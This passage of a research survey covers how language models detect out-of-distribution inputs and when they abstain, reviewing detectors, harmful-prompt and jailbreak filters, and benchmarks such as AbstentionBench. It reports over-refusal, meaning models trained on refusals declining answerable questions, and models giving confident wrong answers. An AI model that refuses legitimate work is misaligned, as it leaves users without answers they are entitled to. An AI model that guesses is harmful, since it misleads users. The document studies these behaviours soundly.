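Before 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a model to classify the reference texts and then measured distances inside it. Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained model that processes text but doesn't generate it, without fine-tuning. Their reference set was newsgroup posts. Mahalanobis distance separated these posts from six other collections with an AUROC of 1.000, and from a seventh, long film reviews, with an AUROC of 0.990.

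Fine-tuning made the results worse. At a threshold that 95% of the newsgroup posts passed, no text from RTE, a collection of sentence pairs, passed with the pretrained model, but 24.8% passed with the best fine-tuned version. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the embeddings cluster. The pretrained model places the newsgroup posts in one cluster, well away from other collections. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one group per topic, and outside texts fall between the groups.

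The untuned model's advantage reversed when the inside and outside texts came from the same collection. Uppaal and colleagues divided a set of news stories by category and treated some categories as outside. The untuned model's AUROC dropped to 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with nearest neighbours, while fine-tuned versions reached 0.925. Fine-tuning had taught the model to separate categories, which this test required.

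Liu and colleagues found a similar split between far and near OOD in much larger models. For the far tests below, the reference set was short film reviews and the outside texts came from other collections. For the near tests, they used requests to a banking or travel assistant and treated half the request types as outside. For example, a request to transfer money might be inside and a question about an account balance outside. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning.

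| LLaMA model | Far: film reviews | Near: banking | Near: travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 13 billion | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| 65 billion | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.959 |

The far tests were too easy to show any effect of model size. Scores on the near tests generally rose with model size, though the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its scores to 0.958 on banking and 0.980 on travel, above those of the untuned 65-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning did not harm far detection, perhaps because Liu and colleagues trained the model to write the label as text, whereas earlier work had attached a separate classifier.

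Even the best untuned model would let through many near-OOD questions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain banking requests, the smallest model also accepted 57% of the out-of-domain ones, and the largest accepted 26%. The errors remaining after fine-tuning included questions such as "what is the balance on my bills", which the model confused with questions about a bank balance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the good results of cosine scores to the way large models spread their embeddings. On one set of assistant requests, the average cosine between two RoBERTa embeddings was 0.999, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. For LLaMA the average was 0.473, which leaves more room for angles to differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa's cosine score still reached 0.998 when newsgroup posts were the reference set, which suggests that small differences in angle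 are enough if they are consistent.

### Were the tests too easy?

Newsgroup posts and film reviews differ in much more than subject. The posts are so much longer that reversing Zhang and colleagues' raw-probability score would have separated the two nearly perfectly while measuring little except length. A perfect result on such a pair therefore doesn't show that a detector can recognise an unfamiliar subject.

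Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested the effect of length. One of the paper's scores, adapted from an earlier method, measures how a small model's representations spread out and shift from layer to layer. It separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir grouped the messages by length and sampled equal numbers of spam and normal messages from each group, the AUROC fell to 0.530. On attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, the same adjustment reduced the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455.

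Length does not explain every good result. Another distance score had an AUROC of 0.890 on spam before matching for length and 0.828 afterwards. Matching also changes which texts are in the test, and in one of Saghir's spam comparisons only 30% of the messages remained. Even so, the matched results show that ranking detectors by raw AUROC can put them in the wrong order.

Distance can fail even after matching. Saghir used normal tweets as the reference set and hateful tweets as the outside class. A classifier trained on labelled examples used nine numbers summarising the model's processing to distinguish the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.644. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same nine numbers, scored 0.444 because it ranked hateful tweets as slightly more typical than normal ones.

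The cause was the spread of the hateful tweets. For any group of texts,

average distance = distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

with both terms measured in units of the reference spread. Take the reference set with variances of 4 and 0.25 again. Its own average distance is 2. Now suppose an outside group is centred on (2, 0) and has variances of 1 and 0.0625. Its centre contributes 2²/4 = 1 and its spread contributes 1/4 + 0.0625/0.25 = 0.5, for an average of 1.5. The group is off-centre, but its members still tend to look more typical than the reference texts do.

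Saghir checked this explanation by stretching the hateful tweets' points until their spread matched that of the normal tweets, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the outside group had been more spread out, the same adjustment lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. An operator could not apply the correction, because it requires knowing which texts belong to the outside group.

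The claim of near-perfect detection therefore holds for texts that differ in source, format and subject all at once. The signing-bonus question differs from vaccine questions in subject, but both are short questions. The banking and travel tests are closer to this case, so their AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.96 are a more realistic guide than 1.000.

### Learned pooling over tokens

Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep information that the basic procedure discards. *AP-OOD* changes the step that averages the tokens. Suppose every inside text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every outside text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). The two kinds of text share no tokens, but both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

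*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of direction vectors from inside texts alone, and for each direction w it gives more weight to the tokens that point along w. If w is (1, 1), an inside text's weighted average is close to its token at (1, 1), and the projection on w is close to 2. Both tokens of an outside text project to 0. The squared difference is about 4, which clearly separates the two texts. The method adds up such differences over many directions. If all tokens get equal weight and there are as many directions as embedding dimensions, it reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

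*AP-OOD* used the same summarisation task as Ren and colleagues. With a threshold that 95% of BBC articles passed, its method also let through an average of 4.7% of the outside articles, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail alone, it let through 13%, compared with 92% for Mahalanobis distance.

Translation improved much less. The share of outside texts that passed fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, and about 88% of legal texts still passed. Sentences are shorter than articles and the collections are more alike, so there may be little difference for any detector to find. Results also vary with the model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 on computing texts in this study but 0.34 in Ren and colleagues' experiment, where the translation model had trained for twenty times as many steps.

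### Neighbours in several embeddings

*Trust The Typical* extends the nearest-neighbour approach to harmful prompts. It embeds each prompt with three separate models and draws a ball around each reference prompt, extending to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour. It then records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. Two more numbers come from balls drawn around the new prompts. This gives four numbers per embedding, or twelve in all. A simple statistical model fitted to safe prompts then flags unusual combinations.

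The method used a reference set of about 40,000 safe instructions and requests and no harmful examples. At a threshold that caught 95% of the posts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for the best competing filter. The method did worse on other test sets. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, it wrongly flagged 58.5% of safe prompts. On XSTest the figure was 87.6%, with an AUROC of only 0.580.

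The pattern suggests that the method partly detects format, since harmful requests look like instructions to an assistant and offensive tweets don't. Results on Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, also hint at this. *Trust The Typical* had an AUROC of 0.968 on this dataset when the safe texts were instructions. When Saghir took both the toxic and the non-toxic texts from Civil Comments and matched their lengths, a different distance score had an AUROC of 0.467. Because the detectors differ, this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to test *Trust The Typical* with safe and harmful texts from one source.

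### Features that change across layers

The methods above mostly use one layer. Shaheen and Mendelson instead follow how a text's representation changes from layer to layer. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here about 16,000 features per layer. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "terms related to business acquisitions".

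For each layer, their detector averages the features over the text, drops those that are common in all text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts how often feature i in one layer accompanies feature j in the next over the reference texts. From these counts it estimates the probability of each transition, p(j | i). A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all its pairs of features, so a text with many rare transitions gets a high score.

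Shaheen and Mendelson compared the method with Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Reference and outside texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, long film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts, short film reviews | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| News stories, split by topic | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.970 | 0.975 |
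| 150 types of request (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The method was worse on the far tests but clearly better on news topics, where style gives little help. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute its poor result on CLINC150 to the size of the dictionary. The domain includes 150 narrow types of request, and many of them activate the same broad features. The 9-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on CLINC150 to 0.836, but it did worse than the smaller model on the news topics.

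Readable features also let people inspect the detector's mistakes. With business news as the reference set and technology news as the outside class, the most familiar-looking outside stories included "Intel Posts Higher Profit". The active features concerned revenue and economic conditions, so the error was arguably in the dataset's label rather than the detector. But the feature descriptions are only rough. One feature active in a story about Microsoft's messaging software was labeled "electron interactions and superconductivity".

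### Distance as a sign of a wrong answer

All these detectors follow the domain standard. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* adapts two OOD scores to the answer standard, using them to detect wrong answers in reasoning tasks. It treats the choice of each token as a classification over the vocabulary. Mahalanobis distance would be hard to use here because it needs statistics from the training data, which are very large and often secret.

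The better of the two scores measures how close the model came to choosing another token. The last layer holds a weight vector w for each token and picks the token whose w has the largest product with the current vector z. The distance from z to the boundary between the chosen token a and an alternative b is approximately

|(w_a − w_b) · z| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

If w_a = (1, 0) and w_b = (0, 1), the point z = (3, 1) is 1.41 from the boundary and z = (3, 2.8) is 0.14 from it. The method divides this distance by the length of z, then averages the result over the most likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. It treats a low average as a warning sign. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

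| Model and questions | Perplexity | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), common sense | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2, school mathematics | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2, algebra | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), common sense | 0.619 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5, school mathematics | 0.715 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5, algebra | 0.717 | 0.782 |

The gain over perplexity is consistent, and the calculation adds only about 2% to the time per token. But with an AUROC below 0.8, the method would miss many wrong answers or block many right ones. The gain is also smaller on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long and there is less to average.

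This score reflects how narrowly one token outscored the others, much as classifier confidence does. Although it comes from OOD detection, it doesn't measure unfamiliarity, since school mathematics is an ordinary subject. *LPDS* (2026) is closer to using a reference set. It generates variations of a problem, collects the model's responses to the ones the model solved correctly, and computes a new response's Mahalanobis distance from them. A chatbot operator could rarely do this, because it requires many versions of the same question with known answers.

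## Models trained or prompted to say they do not know

The detectors described so far run alongside a language model and use its probabilities or vectors. An operator using a closed model often has access to neither and must rely on the model to say in its reply that it does not know. Developers can train a model to do this, and operators can ask for it in the prompt. Both methods usually follow the answer standard, under which the model should say "I don't know" whenever its answer would be wrong, whatever the subject.

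### Predicting whether the model knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested two kinds of self-assessment in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "True" when judging its own proposed answer. Terven and colleagues later trained a model to improve this kind of score.

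The second, P(IK), stands for the probability that "I know" and needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model an extra output that reads the question and returns a number p between 0 and 1. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. If k of the 30 are right, the loss for that question is

loss(p) = −(k/30) log p − (1 − k/30) log(1 − p)

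which is smallest when p = k/30. A model that answers the signing-bonus question correctly in 6 of 30 attempts therefore learns to give it 0.2, and one that gets a question about vaccine doses right 27 times learns to give that 0.9. The training needs an answer key, but the key lets it catch errors that the model makes consistently. If all 30 attempts give the same wrong date, they agree perfectly and the target is still zero.

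After training on trivia questions, P(IK) still helped somewhat to predict whether the model could answer questions on other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, but its values were poorly calibrated. A threshold of 0.8 chosen on trivia would not mean 80% accuracy on tax questions. Terven and colleagues had the same problem when they reused their trivia settings on Google queries. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document. This is useful for a chatbot with a knowledge base, because whether it can answer a question may depend on which entry is in the prompt.

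### Fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model an answer to every question, including questions whose answers it never learned in pretraining. It may then learn to produce an answer whether or not it has one. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) changes the examples to fit what the model already knows:

1. Put every training question to the model before fine-tuning.
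2. Compare its answers with the key and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Write out each question with the correct answer, followed by a query about whether the model is sure. Add "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on all of these examples.

The tuned model gives an answer and then labels it as sure or unsure, so an operator can hide the answers labeled unsure. A blunter version replaces the answer with "I don't know" for every question in the second group. *R-Tuning* reports that this ability carried over to tasks outside the training set, and that training a model this way gave better uncertainty estimates than measuring uncertainty only at test time.

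The split into two groups is cruder than Kadavath and colleagues' use of 30 samples. On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will guess correctly about a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess trains it to express certainty. The groups are also specific to the model used to create them, so reusing them to train a larger model will teach it to be unsure about things it knows.

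### A default refusal and what switches it off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, investigates the mechanism behind such abstentions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model's features, internal patterns that people can often describe in words, strengthen or weaken one another. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question and makes the model more likely to say it can't answer. Another group responds to familiar names and suppresses the first.

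The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name activated the familiarity features, which turned off the default refusal. The model said it could find no record of Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, when asked the same question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it changed only the suspected cause.

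The same mechanism explains some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to cancel the refusal, but the model evidently couldn't recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title. The signal responds to whether the name is familiar, but the model uses it to decide whether it can answer the question. In the terms used for detectors, the signal meets the domain standard, but this decision requires the answer standard. A well-known person's birthday would therefore be a hard case for the model.

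This account is based on one model and a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features in a simplified copy of the model, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Offering "I don't know" as an option

An operator can't rewire a model but can change the prompt. An early measurement of what this gains and costs comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, a broad evaluation of the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 knew little about events after September 2021. Wang and colleagues gave both models multiple-choice questions about the news, 855 from 2020 and 263 from January to March 2023, and treated the 2023 questions as outside the models' knowledge. They used three measures:

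- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- refusal rate = refusals / all questions
- meaningful accuracy = right answers / questions the model did not refuse

Accuracy is therefore meaningful accuracy multiplied by one minus the refusal rate. In a second run, the researchers added "I don't know" to the listed choices and counted choosing it as a refusal. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

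| Model and questions | "I don't know" listed | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Meaningful accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | no | 73.5% | 15.9% | 87.3% | 10.6% |
| | yes | 69.9% | 13.7% | 81.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4, 2020 | no | 77.4% | 14.7% | 90.8% | 7.8% |
| | yes | 60.8% | 36.7% | 96.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | no | 44.5% | 35.7% | 69.2% | 19.8% |
| | yes | 32.3% | 50.6% | 65.4% | 17.1% |
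| GPT-4, 2023 | no | 20.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 7.2% |
| | yes | 9.5% | 89.0% | 86.2% | 1.5% |

GPT-4 refused nearly three-quarters of the 2023 questions, so it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy was less than half of GPT-3.5's. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors would therefore choose the wrong model by comparing accuracy alone.

With the extra option, GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers but lost even more right ones. On the 2020 questions, its right answers fell by 16.6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 5.4, or about three right answers lost for each error avoided. If wrong answers were penalized, the option would raise GPT-4's score there only if the penalty were more than about three times the credit for a right answer. On the 2023 questions, it lost just under two right answers for each error avoided. GPT-3.5 refused slightly less often with the option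 on the 2020 questions and made more mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that replacing one choice with "none of the above" made their models less accurate and less well calibrated.

When the two models did answer the 2023 questions, they were right about 70% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Wang and colleagues found that the models could infer some answers without having seen the news. A question about an event after the cutoff is outside the training domain by date, but its answer may still be easy to guess.

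Adding solved examples to a prompt can make a model much less likely to abstain. When Wang and colleagues put five solved news questions before each 2020 question, GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 15.9% to 1.3%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so almost all the former refusals became errors, and wrong answers rose from 10.6% to 26.6% of responses. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 84.4% with the examples. All the examples ended in a definite answer, which may have led GPT-3.5 to give one too. Operators who put sample exchanges in a system prompt could include a few abstentions, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

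### AbstentionBench

News questions test one reason to abstain, while *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers six kinds of reason. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2024. The datasets mix questions that a model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The table gives recall for a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

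| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale: the answer may have changed since training | The latest audience score of a television series | 0.95 |
| Answer unknown: nobody knows | "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" | 0.79 |
| Underspecified intent | Asking when "we" last missed a tournament | 0.82 |
| Subjective | "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | "How many bolts in total does it take?" | 0.69 |
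| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 0.53 |

Only the first two rows bear directly on questions outside a model's training. The model has no information about the latest audience score, and no corpus contains the host of the 2050 Olympics. By contrast, the Orwell question is about a very famous book and author, and a model can resolve an unclear "we" by asking who is meant. This small model did well on stale questions and fairly well on unknown ones, so its average understates how well it recognised the limits of its knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that models were generally weak except on questions with unknown answers.

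Some datasets in the underspecified-context group supply a passage and ask about something it doesn't mention, such as a university's February event when the text covers only January and May. A chatbot faces the same situation when its knowledge base lacks the answer. Other items in the group are mathematics and science problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything except the final question. These test whether a model notices that information is missing.

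The stale label can also be misleading. For the FreshQA dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the answer keys of October 28 and December 18, 2024, and marked a question as needing abstention if its answer had changed. A model trained on data up to 2023 might sensibly warn that its information is old, but the benchmark would count this as an unnecessary abstention if the answer happened not to change in those seven weeks.

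#### How the benchmark recognises an abstention

Abstention here covers "I don't know", requests for clarification, caveats, and partial answers that point out what can't be answered. Searching for set phrases would miss many of these, so Kirichenko and colleagues used another copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. They labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to adjust the judge, and tested it on the other half. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 88% of replies. It missed 17% of the abstentions that people had found, and 14% of the replies it counted as abstentions were not abstentions according to the human labels.

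GPT-4o was about as accurate, at 89%, with fewer false positives and more misses. The judge's prompt included whether each question called for abstention, with a warning not to rely on this much. That could bias the judge toward the expected label on borderline replies. It matters less when comparing models on the same questions, since the hint is the same for every model.

#### Size and reasoning

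Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters had the best average, 0.71, just ahead of GPT-4o at 0.69. On FreshQA, more accurate models were less likely to abstain when they should have, so a model that answers more questions correctly may still fail to detect when its information is out of date.

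Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were made from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
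| s1.1, made from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, and it also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. Given only the question about the bolts, s1.1 assumed it was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Another problem was to find how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall. The trace mentioned several times that the ladder's length was missing, but s1.1 still chose a definite speed from the list of options as its final answer. A system that hides the trace would therefore also hide these signs that information is missing. Counting doubts in the trace as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision, because s1.1 also expresses doubt on questions it should answer.

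When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose and its abstention stayed level or fell. They suspect the cause is the training reward, which gives credit for a correct final answer but none for recognising that there isn't one. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in benchmarks.

The evidence on this cause is mixed. The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a copy after each stage of training, so recall can be compared across stages. At 70 billion parameters, it was 0.49 after pretraining, 0.57 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.67 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.66 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The last stage lowered recall by one point at this size and by two at 8 billion parameters, far less than 24. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close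 to GPT-4o's. Reasoning training evidently does not have to cause a severe loss of abstention. The gain from preference training also partly answers the worry that human ratings reward confident replies, although Tülu's training data included examples similar to some of the test questions.

#### A system prompt that lists when to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt instructing the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a mistake. The prompt also gave a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. It raised recall for ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. The researchers still doubt that it solves the underlying problem, since it lists the same situations that the benchmark tests. A user's question may call for abstention for a reason the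 prompt does not list.

### Reasoning models and events after the cutoff

The 24-point drop is an average over all the scenarios, so it doesn't show how reasoning training affects responses to questions about recent events. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using news questions from 2023, within every model's training period, and from August to December 2025, after every cutoff. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. A good result is a low refusal rate on the 2023 questions and a high one on the 2025 questions.

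| Type of model | Refused, 2023 questions | Refused, late-2025 questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before reasoning training | 12.4% | 24.5% | 12.1 points |
| Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 16.7% | 9.7 points |
| Reasoning copied from a stronger model's outputs (distillation) | 5.0% | 8.2% | 3.1 points |
| Fine-tuned on written reasoning traces | 73.6% | 77.4% | 3.8 points |

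The models in the last row refused the most late-2025 questions, but they refused nearly as many from 2023, so their refusals were almost no help in telling which questions fell after the cutoff. A refusal rate on outside questions therefore means little alone. The distilled models, by contrast, answered nearly everything. One of them, made from Llama 3.1 8B, refused 6.5% of the late-2025 questions, compared with 37.0% for the original.

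The averages hide one clear improvement. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters refused about 16% of the questions from each period. Its reasoning counterpart refused 4.4% of the 2023 questions and 23.9% of the late-2025 ones, and its exact-match accuracy on the 2023 questions was 14.8%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary model. So reinforcement learning can accompany better recognition of the cutoff, at least in one model.

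These are small models, and the system prompt discouraged "I don't know" by asking for the exact answer and no other information. Exact-match accuracy was mostly below 10% even on the 2023 questions, so by the answer standard the models should have abstained on most of those too. The study's rule was that they should answer them, which follows the domain standard. A question's date was also a poor guide to its difficulty. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model correctly answered 21% of the 2023 questions and 23% of the late-2025 ones, counting replies that matched the right answer exactly or contained it. One late-2025 question asked which illness could be more severe that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, which a model could guess without reading the news.

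Kini and colleagues suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training has moved a model's replies from the original model's, and treating a large value as a warning. For the smallest models, the divergence on news questions was 294 after fine-tuning on traces, 12 after distillation and 8 after reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned on traces did refuse most things. However, a low divergence does not guarantee that a model still abstains when it should. Distillation and reinforcement learning each cut the refusal rate on late-2025 questions from 29% to about 14%, with a smaller divergence than ordinary instruction training produces.

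### Learning to compare solutions

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to protect a model's ability to abstain before reinforcement learning begins. They argue that refusal-based methods train the wording of the reply but not the reasoning behind it. Their method instead teaches a model to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

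Li, Zhou and colleagues had models of three sizes write several solutions to each of 8,556 mathematics problems, then paired the solutions. Some pairs came from one model and others from models of different sizes. A third group paired a correct solution from a smaller model with an incorrect one from a larger model, so that the verdict could not be predicted from model size or solution length. A much larger model compared each pair eight times and could prefer either solution, rate both good or rate both bad. The researchers kept a pair only if at least five verdicts agreed. They trained their own model on 70,352 of these comparisons, then on worked solutions, and finally by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

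The comparisons do not train the model to say "I don't know", so any gain in abstention must come from a general tendency to detect weak reasoning, including its own. The table gives F1 scores for abstention on AbstentionBench for 14-billion-parameter models, with and without an explicit instruction to abstain where appropriate.

| Training before or during reinforcement learning | Mathematics accuracy | Abstention F1, no instruction | Abstention F1, with instruction |
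|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,500 worked solutions | 67.2% | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| About 80,000 worked solutions | 65.9% | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| Added rewards for abstaining | 67.5% | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.4% | 66.4 | 73.4 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues emphasise a gain of 5.6 points over the first row, which used much less data. The gain over the second row, which used about the same amount, is 2.0 points. In that same comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model gains 0.5 points and the 4-billion-parameter model does 2.5 points worse. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from more training of any kind. The evidence is stronger that the method improves both abilities at once, since it gave the highest mathematics accuracy at all three sizes.

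Including the comparisons also reduced the loss in F1 from reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 14.9 points without them and 4.9 with them. The three larger models lost between 1.2 and 2.6 points without the comparisons and at most 0.5 with them.

The instruction to abstain raised recall but lowered precision. For the 14-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, recall rose from 51.8% to 62.5% and precision fell from 92.5% to 88.9%. The changes were larger for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for abstaining. Its recall rose from 48.2% to 72.0%, but its precision fell from 88.5% to 78.0%, so more than a fifth of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

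Fine-tuning directly on refusals left a model less accurate on answerable questions than training on comparisons did. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained another model on about 23,000 unanswerable problems, with solutions that ended in an abstention, and 57,000 answerable ones. At 14 billion parameters, it had a higher abstention F1 than the model trained on comparisons, but it answered only 76.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2%. With the instruction to abstain, the gap was wider, at 68.1% compared with 84.0%. The refusal examples here were problems that have no answer, whereas *R-Tuning* picks its examples by what the model got wrong. But any method that trains on ready-made refusals can teach a model to refuse too much, so reports of its success should include accuracy on ordinary questions.

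### What web search changes

A model that can search the web can answer questions its training data doesn't cover. Asked about yesterday's news, it should look up the answer instead of abstaining. The reference set becomes the pages its search can reach, and a question falls outside that set only if none of those pages contains the answer.

Models with search are somewhat worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves by length and similarity so that a model could not tell them apart by style. For example, they paired "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" with a question about where the last World Cup took place. Nine models answered the questions both without search and with up to ten Wikipedia searches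 per question.

| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search helped overall, with a gain of 13.3 points on answerable questions and a loss of 7.0 on the others. (The paper reports these changes in relative terms, as 24.0% and 12.8%.) Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes 3, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Most models were harmed only modestly, and several abstained as often with search as without it on questions whose answers nobody knows, the category closest to this report's subject.

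With OpenAI's o4-mini, the share of correct answers rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept falling. Xie and colleagues call the extra searches over-searching. They also report that more reasoning effort reduced o4-mini's abstention, but the rate fell only from 46.6% at the lowest setting to 45.4% at the highest, a difference of about seven questions. The computation per correct response clearly increased, nearly tripling.

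Search probably lowers abstention for the same reason that retrieval misleads the vaccine chatbot. Both always return something, and a page on a related subject looks like support. But Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more when the results included negative evidence, such as a statement that the answer is not known. That is reason enough for a health department's knowledge base to include an entry explaining that nobody can predict the next variant.

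Li, Zhou and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter models on 458 questions with retrieved passages. For some questions, the passages contradicted one another with no way to tell which was right. On those questions, the untrained base model abstained 42.1% of the time, the model with standard training 31.6%, and the model trained on comparisons 35.1%. The base model's lead is less impressive because it answered only 68.4% correctly when the passages agreed, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on comparisons.

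### Measuring how readily a model guesses

Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer current, so the results are a poor guide to how often the leading models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tries to measure this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and gives each model a "hallucination rate".

A rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's answers were wrong. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right:

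hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. A model with a rate of 60% guesses in six out of ten such cases and abstains in the other four.

A low rate doesn't mean more right answers, or even fewer wrong ones. Take two invented models and 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
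|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 14/70 = 20% |

Model B guesses much less readily, but it lacks the right answer so often that it still makes more mistakes than model A. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 per error. Model A would score 68 and model B 16. With a penalty of 9, model A would still score higher, at −28 against −96, but both would do worse than a model that never answered.

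## Assistants told to keep to one subject

Training a model to say "I don't know" doesn't help an operator who wants an assistant to keep to one subject, because the model often knows the answer to an off-topic question. A bank's assistant built on a general-purpose model can probably explain photosynthesis correctly, so a check for whether the model knows the answer wouldn't flag the question. The bank still wants a refusal because the question is outside the assistant's declared scope.

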